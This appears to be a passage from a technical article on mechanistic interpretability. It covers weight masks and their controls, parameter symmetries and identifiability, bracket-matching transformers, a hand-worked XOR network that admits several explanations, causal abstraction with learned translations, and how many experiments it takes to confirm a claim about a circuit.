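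Another experiment supports this suspicion. When the researchers inverted a mask in the hidden layers only and left the first and last layers whole, the network still got about 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had just deleted. So the mask had found weights that can add, but the hidden layers contained others that could do the same. Pairs of masks trained on the same task in an image classifier overlapped by 93% on average, which shows that the search is stable but not that it finds every weight that can do the task.

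### Comparing trained and random networks

The obvious control is to train a mask on a random network of the same design and measure how well it does. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used this control in testing whether BERT, a 2018 language model, had learned grammar. The paper compared masks with the usual method, which trains a small classifier on the model's activations. The masks removed whole neurons, and every method also trained a final layer to produce the answers. The table gives scores out of 100.

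| Task and method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Sentence structure, classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Sentence structure, retraining all weights | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names of people and places, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |

For sentence structure, the mask on trained BERT scored 33 points higher than the mask on random layers, so most of that ability came from training. For parts of speech, the gap was only six points, because a word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, also found that their masks did substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

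Limiting the mask's complexity is a second safeguard. A mask with one gate per weight in BERT has 42 million gates, each storing one bit of information about the task. Cao and colleagues reduced the number of bits by giving many weights the same gate. With one gate for each of 72 matrices, or 72 bits in total, the masks still did well on sentence structure and parts of speech, while the classifier's accuracy collapsed below roughly 20,000 bits. Choosing which of 72 matrices to keep leaves little room to build a parser from scratch, so this result is better evidence that the mask found an ability already in BERT than a high score from a mask over single weights. The bit count leaves out the trained final layer, though.

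### Testing what the mask leaves out

If a mask has found the whole circuit, the network should fail at the task once that circuit is removed. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) builds this test into training. Its method, DiscoGP, masks both the weights and the connections between components. It has one penalty for disagreeing with the full model, one for circuit size, and one that pushes the network without the circuit towards giving every answer equal probability.

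The complement test is much more informative when the mask was not trained to pass it. The third penalty rewards a mask whenever deleting its weights ruins the rest of the network. A mask could satisfy it by including a few weights that nearly every task needs, even if it missed a backup route. When Csordás and colleagues inverted their masks, a failure was stronger evidence because training had not encouraged it.

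*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applies DiscoGP to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, with random models as a control. The table gives accuracy on new recordings for some of the tasks.

| Task and model | Full trained model | Mask on trained model | Mask on random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
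| Consonants, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Keywords, HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Emotions, HuBERT | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| Fake speech, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 92% | 88.7% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues argue that the gap between trained and random models, usually about 10 points, shows that the masks recover structure learned in training. This is convincing for consonants, but there is no gap for fake speech.

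The vowel result worries me more. The circuit, with 3.1% of the weights, was 30 points more accurate than the model it was supposed to explain, and even a masked random model beat the full trained one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that learning the masks adds some capacity to adapt, as fine-tuning does, and suggest that deleting weights may also remove noise. Under either explanation, a subnetwork that does a task much better than the original isn't a good description of how the original does it.

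### Restoring deleted parts

Bushnaq and colleagues tested small subnetworks more harshly, using the adversary from their decomposition method. Given "The princess lost", their four-layer language model predicted "her" with probability 0.586. They then searched the pieces of its weights for the smallest set that still predicted "her".

They did this in two ways. The first kept pieces that were enough to preserve the prediction when all the others were deleted. The second also required the prediction to survive when an adversary restored any fraction of any deleted piece.

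| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the others deleted | Probability after the adversary restores some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Together they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the adversary needed only four optimization steps to destroy the prediction. The full model also has pieces that favour different words and pieces that counteract them, and the adversary can restore the first kind without the second. Restoring random amounts during the search led to 14 pieces that failed just as badly.

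The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the 150, so the simpler search did find something real, but the claim that the rest is irrelevant was wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects a large share of published circuits, including those from learned masks. Most researchers test a mask only with everything else fully deleted, and nothing in the training makes it robust to partial deletion. The suspicion is reasonable, but they haven't confirmed it for any published mask. They tested a few prompts in one small model, and they masked pieces from their own decomposition, not single weights. A mask trained on thousands of examples may also be more robust than one trained on a single sentence.

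The adversary's standard is also hard to meet. Even the 150 pieces lost some probability under it and ended below the full model's 0.586.

### The masked network is a different network

A network might have two routes from its input to its output, one that multiplies by 2 and one that multiplies by −1, so that together they return the input unchanged. A mask trained on doubling would delete the second route and get every answer right using a weight that is already in the network, even though the full network doesn't double its input.

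In larger networks, deleting weights also changes which neurons switch on. A ReLU neuron that receives 3 through one weight and −4 through another is off, but it switches on if the mask removes the second weight. The first weight keeps its value, but it now affects the neuron's output, which it did not do on that input in the original network.

A successful mask shows that the remaining weights can do the task by themselves, and a random control shows how much of that ability is due to training. Neither result identifies the algorithm, so someone still has to interpret the remaining weights and then check that interpretation against the full network, which includes the deleted weights.

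This matters when researchers use masks to draw conclusions about algorithms. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then trained masks on a narrower set of commands in which "jump" appears only alone. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in an LSTM the masks removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks rely on weights for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. But the penalty removes anything that the narrower set doesn't need, which could include the weights that connect "jump" to a general rule for "twice". The full networks had learned those combinations, but we can't tell from the masks whether they used such a rule or separate weights for each combination.

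## Different weights, same function

Some changes to a network's weights, called parameter symmetries, leave its output the same on every input. The simplest ones only rename the network's internal quantities or measure them in different units, so they leave the algorithm the same too. If such a change can make a pattern in the weights appear or disappear, the pattern is not evidence for any algorithm.

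### Four changes that leave the output alone

- **Reordering neurons.** The next layer adds up the neurons' contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! equivalent orders, a number with 1,167 digits.
- **Rescaling a ReLU neuron.** For any positive λ, max(0, λt) = λ · max(0, t). Multiplying a neuron's input weights and constant by λ and dividing its output weights by λ therefore changes nothing.
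- **Changing coordinates inside an attention head.** For any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K. The QK product becomes W_QᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K, which is W_QᵀW_K again. Another matrix can do the same to W_V and W_O without changing the OV product.
- **Rotating the residual stream.** Multiply everything that components write by a rotation R, and put Rᵀ in front of everything they read. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix, every component receives the same numbers as before. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so R must also leave the vector of all ones in place, as *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) points out.

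In the smallest GPT-2 model, each head's two coordinate changes have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free parameters. Across all the heads, that is about 1.2 million, or 1% of the model's weights.

For an attention layer on its own, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that, outside a negligible set of weights, the only weight changes that preserve the layer's function are reordering heads and changing their coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes an exception. Two heads with the same QK product can divide one OV product between them in any way without changing the output, so there is no answer to how much of the work each head does.

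### What the changes leave fixed

| Change | What it alters | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | A neuron's number in the layer | The set of neurons and their connections |
| Rescaling | The size of a neuron's input weights | Ratios between its input weights; each input weight times each output weight |
| Head coordinates | All four matrices of the head | The QK and OV products |
| Rotation | Single entries of the residual stream | Dot products between what one component writes and another reads, and so the virtual weights and token tables |

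Only quantities in the last column can be evidence about the algorithm. The waves that Nanda and colleagues found in their embedding matrix qualify because the researchers combined all 128 rows for each frequency, and a rotation of the residual stream mixes the rows but preserves the total size of each wave. The phases that Yip and colleagues read from neurons also qualify, since a phase depends on ratios between weights.

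The scale of a trained neuron's weights reflects the training method. Suppose a neuron's input weights have length 6 and its output weights have length 1.5. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 6² + 1.5² = 38.25 here. Rescaling both lengths to 3 gives the same function with a penalty of 18, so weight decay pushes the two lengths towards being equal.

Training can also favour particular coordinates. In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, almost any rotation of the residual stream would turn zeros into nonzero weights, breaking the sparsity constraint used in training. It is therefore reasonable to look for meaning in these models' individual channels.

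### One head in two forms

The table shows a head before and after a coordinate change, where M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The head works in two dimensions and reads a residual stream with two entries, one for each of two features. The example vectors are for a present word and an earlier word that both have the residual vector (1, 1).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 1) |
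| Rows of W_K | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (−2, 1) |
| Query for the present word | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Key for the earlier word | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Attention score | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Rows of W_QᵀW_K | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |

The head gives every pair of words the same score as before. In the product, each feature matches itself, and the first counts double. The −2 in the new key matrix doesn't mean that the first feature inhibits something, though someone who reads only that matrix might think so.

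Recording activations does not avoid the problem, because the query and key vectors change along with the matrices. In this tiny head, a suitable M could turn W_Q into any invertible matrix, so W_Q alone carries no information about what the head does. In GPT-2, W_Q shows which 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream the head reads, but the coordinates the head uses for that subspace are arbitrary.

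### When the function fixes the weights

If symmetries like these were the only way for two networks to compute the same function, the function would determine everything in the weights that can count as evidence. Mathematicians call such weights identifiable.

The oldest results concern neurons that use tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of a ReLU. Sussmann showed in 1992 that if a network with one hidden layer has no removable neurons, its function fixes the weights up to reordering the neurons and flipping their signs (recounted in Grillo and Montúfar, 2026, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*). Flipping works because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), but rescaling does not, because tanh(2t) is not 2 tanh(t). With three hidden neurons, this leaves 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent sets of weights. The condition fails if, for example, two neurons have identical input weights, because only the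 sum of their output weights then matters.

Fefferman and Markel proved a similar result for deep tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. Under conditions that almost all weights meet, a network's function determines even its number of layers.

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a weaker result for ReLU networks with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture, at least one setting of the weights is determined, up to reordering and rescaling, by the function the network computes, if one ignores degenerate networks such as those whose neurons cancel exactly.

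Their proof uses folds, the places where a neuron switches on or off and the slope of the output changes:

1. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, such as 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 = 0. The line reveals the neuron's weights up to a factor, because x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 = 0 is the same line.
2. A later neuron's fold bends where it crosses the fold of an earlier neuron, because the earlier neuron's switch changes the later one's input. The bends therefore show which folds belong to the first layer.
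3. After recovering the first layer, one can set it aside and treat the second layer in the same way.

If the folds barely cross, nobody can tell which layer each one came from. Phuong and Lampert therefore constructed a network whose folds cross enough to identify the layer of each.

Later theorems cover more designs. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) deals with layers that are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar require only two or more units in the input and in each hidden layer, and prove that every such design has a region of identifiable weights. In that region, the number of independent ways to change the function equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one free scale. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights, so its function can change in ten independent ways.

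Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions of weight space in which no neuron can be removed but some weights can still vary without changing the function. So identifiable and unidentifiable networks both occupy positive volume in weight space, and the theorems do not establish which kind training produces.

A simple example shows how such hidden symmetries can mislead a reader. These two sums of three ReLU neurons are equal for all inputs:

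max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The networks max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) compute the same function. This follows from max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t), because the extra terms x₁, x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂) add up to zero. For example, both networks give 1 for the input (1, −3). But whenever a neuron in one network is on, its counterpart in the other is off, so one network seems to detect positive inputs and the other negative ones. This requires an exact relation between the weights, which random weights would almost never have.

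The ReLU theorems also assume that we know the function throughout a continuous region of inputs. The XOR and modular-addition networks receive only a finite list of inputs, which constrain the weights much less. For example, max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1) agree when x is 0 or 1 but differ in between.

### Removing the free directions

On a limited set of inputs, a network's weights can often move in further directions without changing its loss or outputs. Researchers call this degeneracy. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is a central obstacle to reverse engineering, because weights that have no effect obscure the ones that do.

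Free directions can be hard to count. If the loss is L = w₁² and the network has two other weights, both are free, so there is one effective parameter. If L = w₁²w₂², the loss stays at zero when either weight moves away from zero alone, but not when both do. The points of zero loss form a cross, and there is again one effective parameter.

The general definition uses the volume of the region where the loss is below some small number ε. If this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, the network has 2λ effective parameters. For L = w², the region is |w| < √ε, so λ is ½ and the weight counts as one parameter. For L = w⁴, λ is ¼ and the weight counts as half a parameter. Different functions can have the same average loss, so Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure how far the outputs move from those of the original network.

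They identify three sources of degeneracy:

- **Redundant activations.** Suppose one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others on the training data. Adding 1 to a later neuron's weights from those two and subtracting 1 from its weight for their sum changes nothing.
- **Ignored signals.** If the later layers don't respond to some direction in a layer, the weights that write in that direction may be free.
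- **Synchronized neurons.** ReLU neurons that are always on for the same inputs act together like a single matrix, so one can mix their signals before the ReLU and undo the mixing afterwards, as long as the neurons still switch together. The same applies to two attention heads with identical attention patterns.

They proposed removing these degeneracies before interpreting a network, by rewriting it in coordinates that stay the same when the weights change in ways that don't affect the network's function. They expected the rewritten network to have fewer interactions and be easier to understand.

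Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *The Local Interaction Basis*. For each layer, they dropped the directions in which activations hardly vary and those that hardly affect the next layer. They then aligned the remaining coordinates with the directions that affect the next layer most. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which is based only on how much the activations vary.

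| Networks | Result compared with PCA |
|---|---|
| Five modular-addition transformers | 3 irrelevant directions in the middle layer, against about 14; fewer interactions across attention in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three; no consistent gain in separating frequencies |
| Five small image classifiers | Fewer interactions in every layer; a single direction per layer separates animals from vehicles |
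| GPT-2 Small and a story model with 1 million weights | Fewer interactions in some layers; features no easier to interpret |

In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others made little sense. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a negative result. They suspect the method failed because it assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Under superposition a layer has more, so no change of coordinates can give each feature its own coordinate.

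Parameter decomposition later built on this idea. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version, which looks for directions in weight space where moving the weights changes the network's output on some inputs but not on others.

### Many ways to match brackets

Networks trained separately on the same task can differ by much more than symmetries can explain. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this using strings of brackets. A string is balanced if every closing bracket matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so "([])" is balanced and "([)]" is not. The natural way to predict the next closing bracket is to keep a list of open brackets and look at the last one. A transformer that works like this would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported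 such attention patterns.

Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that the second layer's attention scores need to meet only one main condition for the model to predict perfectly at any length, and can otherwise be almost anything. A matched pair doesn't affect what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. They can cancel if the difference between the two brackets' attention scores is the same for every bracket that attends to them, because the vectors they contribute can then have fixed sizes that offset the difference.

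Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, can solve the task. Suppose each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket contributes the negative of that vector. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving only that of "[", from which the MLP layer can compute that "]" is the right closing bracket. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

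They then trained ordinary two-layer models, with one head per layer, from 40 random starts. All were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. To compare two models, they ran both on the same 16 brackets and added up the squared differences between the models' attention fractions.

| Patterns compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained models with position information | 2.20 |
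| Trained models without it | 2.27 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained models whose first layer gives only type and depth | 0.24 |

The ordinary models differed from one another more than three-quarters as much as random patterns do. None of the four symmetries affects attention fractions, so the models do attend differently. The last row shows that this variation depends heavily on the architecture.

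How closely a model met the balance condition predicted its performance better than the look of its pattern did. On strings about 16 times longer than those in training, models that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. Penalizing models during training for reacting to a balanced block in front of the text reduced the violations and improved accuracy.

A tidy attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input and found heads that attended to closing brackets, even though this doesn't help with copying. The model could copy through the residual stream without using those heads.

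They also proved a result about weights, using the theorems on random subnetworks. With high probability, deleting weights from a random transformer can turn it into a close approximation of any given small transformer, if the random one has four times as many layers and they are somewhat wider. Half of its layers compute the approximation, and the other half only pass their input along. Since the pass-through layers can be at any depth, for any single matrix in the random transformer, two subnetworks can have identical weights in that matrix but compute different functions, and inspecting that matrix alone can't distinguish them.

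This result applies only to single components. Two transformers that compute different functions must have different weights somewhere, so reading every matrix can in principle distinguish them. Wen and colleagues say that their findings do not contradict work that explains the circuits of a particular model. The theorem also concerns subnetworks of random transformers, and a single matrix in a trained one may be more informative. But the theorem does count against the weakest standard of agreement with the weights, which requires only that one matrix show the predicted pattern. The same problem arises in trained networks, where the clock and pizza algorithms have the same waves in two matrices.

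## Same weights, different explanations

A network with fixed weights can have more than one explanation. Two people can know all its weights, run it on every possible input, agree on every number it computes, and still disagree about which algorithm it uses. This can happen even in a network with two neurons.

### An XOR network worked out by hand

The network takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1:

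p = max(0, x + y)

q = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = p − 2q

| Input (x, y) | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is XOR, and there are at least two possible explanations. In the "or" account, p stands for "x or y", q stands for "x and y", and the output is "p and not q". In the counting account, p is the number of inputs that are on, and the network subtracts two when q indicates that both are on.

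We can test both accounts with interchange interventions, treating any output above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0. Half of the possible swaps of p or q between two inputs give a combination of p and q values that also occurs without an intervention. The other half give one of three new combinations, and the table shows one swap for each.

| Swap | p, q | Output | Output after the cutoff | "Or" account predicts | Counting account predicts |
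|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p from (1, 1) into (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p from (0, 1) into (1, 1) | 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| p from (0, 0) into (1, 1) | 0, 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With the cutoff, both accounts pass every swap. Without it, only the counting account predicts the outputs.

Both inputs reach p with a weight of 1, and a ReLU passes on any positive total unchanged, so p is 1 when one input is on and 2 when both are. A neuron that equalled "x or y" would have the same value in both cases, but a single ReLU's output keeps rising with its input once it is positive. Rescaling the neuron would change both numbers but not their ratio. The weights therefore rule out the "or" account as a claim about p's exact value. The raw outputs would also rule it out, but only if someone checked them before applying the cutoff.

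### Explanations that survive

Another explanation remains besides the counting account. Both neurons depend only on the sum s = x + y, so we can describe the network as a single function of s. For s ≥ 0, the output is 1 − |s − 1|, which rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, then falls back to 0 at s = 2. The network folds the number line at 1, so 0 and 2 get the same output. This description follows from the same weights and involves neither logic nor a separate counting step.

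The fold and the count always agree on inputs of 0 and 1. On the input (2, 0), q is 1 although only one input is on, so "subtract two when both are on" is wrong. The fold still gives the right output, 0.

The "or" account also survives in a weaker form. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a constructive abstraction by dividing the network's variables into groups, leaving some out if necessary, and matching each group with one variable of the algorithm. A chosen rule translates each group's activations into the value of its matching variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always give the same result after translation.

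The rule may ignore distinctions. If we translate p as 0 when it is zero and as 1 otherwise, and keep the cutoff on the output, the "or" account passes in every case. The account is true but coarse, because it treats p values of 1 and 2 as the same. Geiger and colleagues use a similar rule in their example, where any output of zero or less counts as "yes".

The difference o = p − q is 0, 1 and 1 when zero, one and two of the inputs are 1, so it equals "x or y" exactly. Since p = o + q, the output p − 2q equals o − q, or "or" minus "and". If we change o and hold q fixed, the output changes exactly as this formula predicts. The weight check therefore showed that "or" is not in neuron p, but it left open whether the network computes "or" at all. The answer depends on whether an explanation may place a variable in a combination of neurons, as much work on language models does.

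### What is left to disagree about

One view is that these differences are only a choice of description. The weights determine every activation on every input and the result of every possible intervention, so people who accept the fold, the count or "or" minus "and" must agree on what the network does with 0s and 1s. Some of the tens of thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for trained XOR networks differ in much the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues start from a related idea, proposing a network's parameters as a candidate for its mechanisms. But they then ask how to divide the parameters into parts, which the parameter values alone do not determine.

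Makou and colleagues offer some evidence for this view in language models. They asked five Pythia models to copy a sequence of tokens, and varied how common those tokens were in the training text. The circuits they found looked specialized for common or rare tokens, but a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. The same tests did detect real differences in small transformers trained to follow two different rules. The researchers studied a narrow copying task, with a smaller replication on verb agreement, and did not test for specialization within a component.

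Others hold that the choice of description is where the real disagreement lies. Someone has to choose the units, the level of detail and the range of inputs, and the XOR network shows that each choice can change the verdict:

- **Units.** "Or" is absent from neuron p and present in p − q.
- **Level of detail.** "Or" is wrong as an exact value of p and right if we only ask whether p is above zero.
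- **Inputs.** "Both are on" is right for 0s and 1s and wrong for (2, 0).

Larger networks raise the same issues. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable. *Weights Read and Write Features* uses activations to choose between decompositions of one matrix because the matrix alone does not determine the choice. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* cites earlier findings that one component can have different functions on different parts of the input. The disputes over modular addition and group multiplication were also partly about the right level of detail.

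A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which connections the test keeps. Makou and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways, first keeping only the connections that the search had selected, then keeping every outgoing connection of any component that was the source of a selected one, as many circuit studies do. The second, looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Someone who used only that test could have concluded that a circuit explained the behaviour when most of the performance came from connections outside it.

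For small networks, the remaining differences seem to be a choice of description, since anyone can calculate the output for (2, 0). In a model with billions of weights, people rely on the description to predict the output on inputs they haven't run, so two descriptions that agree on the tested inputs can lead them to predict different outputs on the others.

### Explanations as tools

A more practical view is that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with a dispute about interventions that change a model's output through a normally dormant pathway. Critics argued that an explanation based on such interventions misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied that it still lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think stating the goal of the explanation resolves the dispute.

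Geiger and colleagues partly agree. They say a network implements an algorithm if the two match after some translation of the network's variables, and they accept that this can hold even for strange translations. But they doubt that every such match explains anything, because people usually want to know what a system will do in new situations.

Their example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A child who has learned the task with faces might check each pair and then compare the results. That child should also manage the task with arrows, provided the same check works on arrows. An explanation that covers only faces would give no reason to expect this.

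Requiring good predictions on new inputs therefore brings back the question of which translations to allow.

### When the translation does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few conditions, an unrestricted translation can match any algorithm to any network. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, each layer's activations determine the input, and each layer can lead to every possible output.

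Because the activations determine the input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input, compute any variable of any algorithm from it, and store the result in one coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the reverse translation produces activations that make the later layers output the answer the algorithm predicts. This only requires the network to have different activations for each input and a way to produce each output.

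The experiments came close to this extreme. On the task with two pairs, a learned translation reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but nonlinear translations could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex translation scored close to 100% at every step, including before training began.

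Linear translations followed the model's real ability much more closely, although they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The learned translation also did poorly when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. It had apparently fitted the training names, so it would be unreliable on new sentences even for someone who only wants predictions.

Another way to limit the translation is to require every step to follow from the weights, so that the network's incoming weights produce each variable and its outgoing weights use it. In a random network, no weights compute whether two objects match. The translation computes this with its own trained layers, which are not part of the network, so an explanation that relies on them fails the check.

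Explanations can still use nonlinear variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. If the network's own neurons decode this encoding, an explanation can cite those neurons' weights.

Geiger and colleagues constructed a circuit that shows what checking an explanation against the weights catches. The circuit computes the final answer for two pairs in one step. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses that result. If someone defines "the second pair matches" as "the unused result agrees with the final answer", the circuit exactly fits an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. Under this definition, intervening on the first pair's result means replacing the rule that computes the final answer. Following the circuit's connections would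 show that the first pair's result doesn't affect the answer.

### Why linear translations are not enough

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that allowing only linear translations does not rule out false matches. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything.

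Suppose the neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while another direction in the model is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The pair of values is then (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman". A researcher picks the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally, and replaces the man's value along it with the woman's. This adds 3 to both values and gives (0, 2). The second value is positive, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The intervention makes it look as if gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the gender neuron has no effect on the model.

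In this imaginary model, the outgoing weights settle the question because they are all zero. Real models are harder to check because the direction that separates the inputs may have other uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one likely false match in Llama-3.1-8B, in the "carry" step of two-digit addition. They gave the model 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and replaced one value inside the model with its counterpart from 18 + 11, which does not. The model then tended to answer 81, as if it had dropped the carry.

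But the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can compensate for missing parts, so the model may still use these directions, but the result makes the carry explanation doubtful. A check against the weights would have to trace how later layers use the carry direction, but the study tested only activations.

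### What finite experiments can establish

Someone who accepts a description still needs to know whether it holds on inputs nobody has run. In November 2026, He and colleagues worked out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They start with the set of all possible mechanisms that would make the claim false, and find the one hardest to distinguish from the real one. D* is the information that each trial provides, on average, for telling the two apart. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

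log(1/α) / D*

trials.

The XOR network shows how D* can be zero. In a second network, neuron p levels off at 1 and the output is p − q. After the cutoff at 0.5, every swap gives the same result in both networks, so no number of swaps distinguishes them. Recording the raw output before the cutoff can distinguish them with one suitable swap. For example, putting p from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives 2 in the XOR network and 1 in the second.

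Checking a claim can also take many more trials when the true figure is close to the claimed threshold. Suppose the claim is that a particular set of attention heads is enough to carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts. At an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a minimum of about 180 trials if the true figure is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%.

He and colleagues tested the theory on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would take. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. Claims that no smaller set is enough take far more interventions, because every smaller set has to be shown to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000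 interventions.

Researchers usually check a claim about a circuit by measuring the circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts. In six GPT-2 models, claims that were wrong by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

According to He and colleagues, access to the weights makes such claims easier to establish but does not remove the need for experiments, because there are too many prompts to run them all. Proofs from the weights avoid the need to sample prompts, but so far they cover only small networks or limited regions of input. Experiments also don't settle which algorithm the network uses, since two researchers could agree that three heads are enough and still describe what those heads compute in incompatible ways.
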